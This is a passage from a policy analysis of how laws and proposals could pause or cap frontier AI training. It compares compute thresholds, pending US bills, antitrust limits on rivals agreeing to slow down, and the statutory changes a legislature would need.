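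A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, the threshold is about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which covers Model 4 but not Model 3. If the price fell below $1.20 per chip-hour, Model 4 would no longer be covered, even though it would be no safer.

The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a model released in March 2027 couldn't be covered before January 2028, however dangerous it was. If it means all the company's covered systems, an established company's new models would be covered immediately. Congress should specify the second meaning.

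The two bills would also conflict. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would override any other law that might authorise a halt because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly mentions Section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. Both bills are still in committee and will lapse in January.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could pause without a law requiring it, but they risk breaking competition law if they agree to do it together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The equivalent EU rule expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development", which fairly describes an agreement to pace AI development.

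Authorities have acted against such agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

AI companies would reply that their agreements would make products safer, whereas those agreements made products more harmful. American courts may not accept that defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, because it is for Congress to decide when competition does more harm than good.

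The legal risk is greatest if companies agree on release dates, amounts of compute or a rate of progress. Shared test methods and incident reports are much less risky because the companies still compete to build better models. A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pre-training run. Rivals can also lobby together for a law that binds them all.

Verifying a joint limit is also a problem, because each company needs information about its rivals' training schedules, which competitors normally shouldn't share. An independent evaluator could confirm each company's compliance without giving the details to its rivals.

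The US government could protect a joint slowdown in several ways:

- The Justice Department can state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement. This is quick, but customers could still sue for triple damages.
- The Defense Production Act already protects companies that carry out voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defence. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose.
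- Congress could create a narrow exemption for safety agreements that a regulator has approved, with an end date.

None of these would protect the companies from European competition law. A statute that sets the limit itself is simpler, because the companies would only have to obey the law and wouldn't need an agreement. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act contains an antitrust exemption.

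### The laws and proposals compared

The last column assumes that each model has a developer large enough to meet any revenue or spending test.

| Law or proposal | What it regulates | Threshold | When it applies | What ends it | Models 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties (indicative); 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Notification around the start of training; most duties at release | For systemic risk, a successful rebuttal | 1: outside. 2: documentation and copyright. 3 and 4: safety duties, possible recall |
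| California, New York, Illinois | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations | Mostly at release; some duties for internal use | No end date | 1–3: none. 4: reports and a framework, but no halt |
| South Korea | AI systems provided to others | 10^26 FLOP, advanced technology and high risk | Probably once provided | No longer meeting a condition | 1–3: no high-performance duties. 4: possible suspension order |
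| China | Generative AI services for the public | No compute test | Before launch | Clearance | 1–4: launch can be delayed |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | None | By agreement | Not applicable | 1–4: voluntary testing |
| US export controls, as used in June | Foreigners' access to named models | None | On receipt of a letter | Commerce lifts the controls | 1–4: access may stop, training continues |
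| FRONTIER Act, Section 8 (bill) | Training, internal use and release | 10^26 operations and imminent catastrophic risk | On an official's order | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | 1–3: outside, unless derived from a halted model. 4: all three can stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Systems offered to others | More than $100 million of compute | After an incident | No fixed limit | 1–3: outside. 4: possible shutdown |
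| Open letter of 2023 | Training | More powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately | At least six months | 1 and 2: probably continue. 3 and 4: probably pause |
| PauseAI | Training and release | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or ability beyond GPT-4 | Before training | Safe methods and democratic control | 1: approval. 2: prohibited if likely to surpass GPT-4. 3 and 4: prohibited unless guaranteed safe |
| Miotti's treaty | Training, possession and use | Regulated above 10^21 FLOP, prohibited above 10^24 | Before and after training | An international agency's decision | 1: regulated. 2–4: prohibited |
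| MIRI draft | Training, chips and research | Monitored above 10^22 FLOP, prohibited above 10^24 | Before training | Agreement that superintelligence can be built safely | 1: approval. 2–4: prohibited |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Models under development | Set by safety institutes | During development | The institutes accept the risk | Depends on the threshold and the tests |
| Amodei's outline | Companies at or near the frontier | Capability, set by an agency | Training, internal use and release | Adequate safeguards, or the end of a 60–90-day wait | 1 and 2: probably unaffected. 3 and 4: depends on capability |
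| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and other advanced AI | Capability, and perhaps technical criteria | Before development | New safety rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent | Depends on the final definitions |

### Why the categories don't fit a cap

The American threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 FLOP, is a hundred times higher than the 10^24 FLOP caps in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the caps costs about $1.4 million and one at the American threshold about $139 million. Both caps would prohibit Models 2 and 3, but American regulators have no list of who trains such models. The EU would learn about Model 3 through the notification duty, but wouldn't automatically learn about Model 2.

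A cap may have to fall every year, but lowering the American threshold would take new legislation, even if the FRONTIER Act passed. The laws and proposals also count operations differently, so the same number can represent different amounts of training.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. On 10,000 chips, Model 4 would reach 10^24 FLOP on day 3. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission by about day 14, and training would reach 10^25 FLOP on day 29, pass the American threshold around day 290 and finish on day 347. California's transparency report would be due only at release. By then, training would have exceeded a cap of 10^24 FLOP nearly a year earlier, and the only remedies left would be to punish the developer and restrict or delete the model.

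The tests of company size would also create loopholes in a pause. A moratorium that exempted companies with low revenue would let a well-funded start-up train Model 4 while Google and OpenAI had to stop, and investors would have a strong incentive to fund such a start-up. A pause therefore has to apply to anyone who starts a large enough training run, including universities and government laboratories.

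### What a legislature would have to add

A conditional pause needs the fewest changes to the law. Congress could pass Section 8, state clearly that it covers a model from the first day of training, let officials use test results from partly trained versions as evidence, and reconcile the section with the AI Kill Switch Act. For a waiting period, Congress would have to let the Secretary restrict the use of a new model in AI research without finding that a catastrophe is imminent, and require companies to keep records of that use.

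A compute cap would require more:

1. A ban on starting a run above the cap without permission. The EU's notification could serve as the application, but two weeks after the start would be too late for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which Model 3 also passes on day 3.
2. A threshold separate from the definition of a frontier model, which officials could lower as well as raise. Otherwise, companies training fairly small models would suddenly have all the duties meant for the largest.
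3. Reports from cloud companies and data centres, so that the regulator doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate.
4. Rules for models that already exist, including how much more training they may receive and whether their developers can use them to design successors.
5. A condition for lifting the cap and someone other than the developers to decide whether it has been met.
6. A power to stop an unauthorised run at once, with quick access to a court. Section 8 offers a good model for the procedure, but exceeding the cap would have to be enough to trigger it.

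Even then, a national law would not apply abroad. An American cap would bind most of the leading developers but not the Chinese ones. The EU can't shut down a data centre in Texas, but it could ban the sale of any model whose training exceeded the cap, wherever the training took place, much as it bans the sale of illegally harvested timber. That would give developers a reason to comply if they wanted European customers, but not if they trained a model only for their own use or for their own government.
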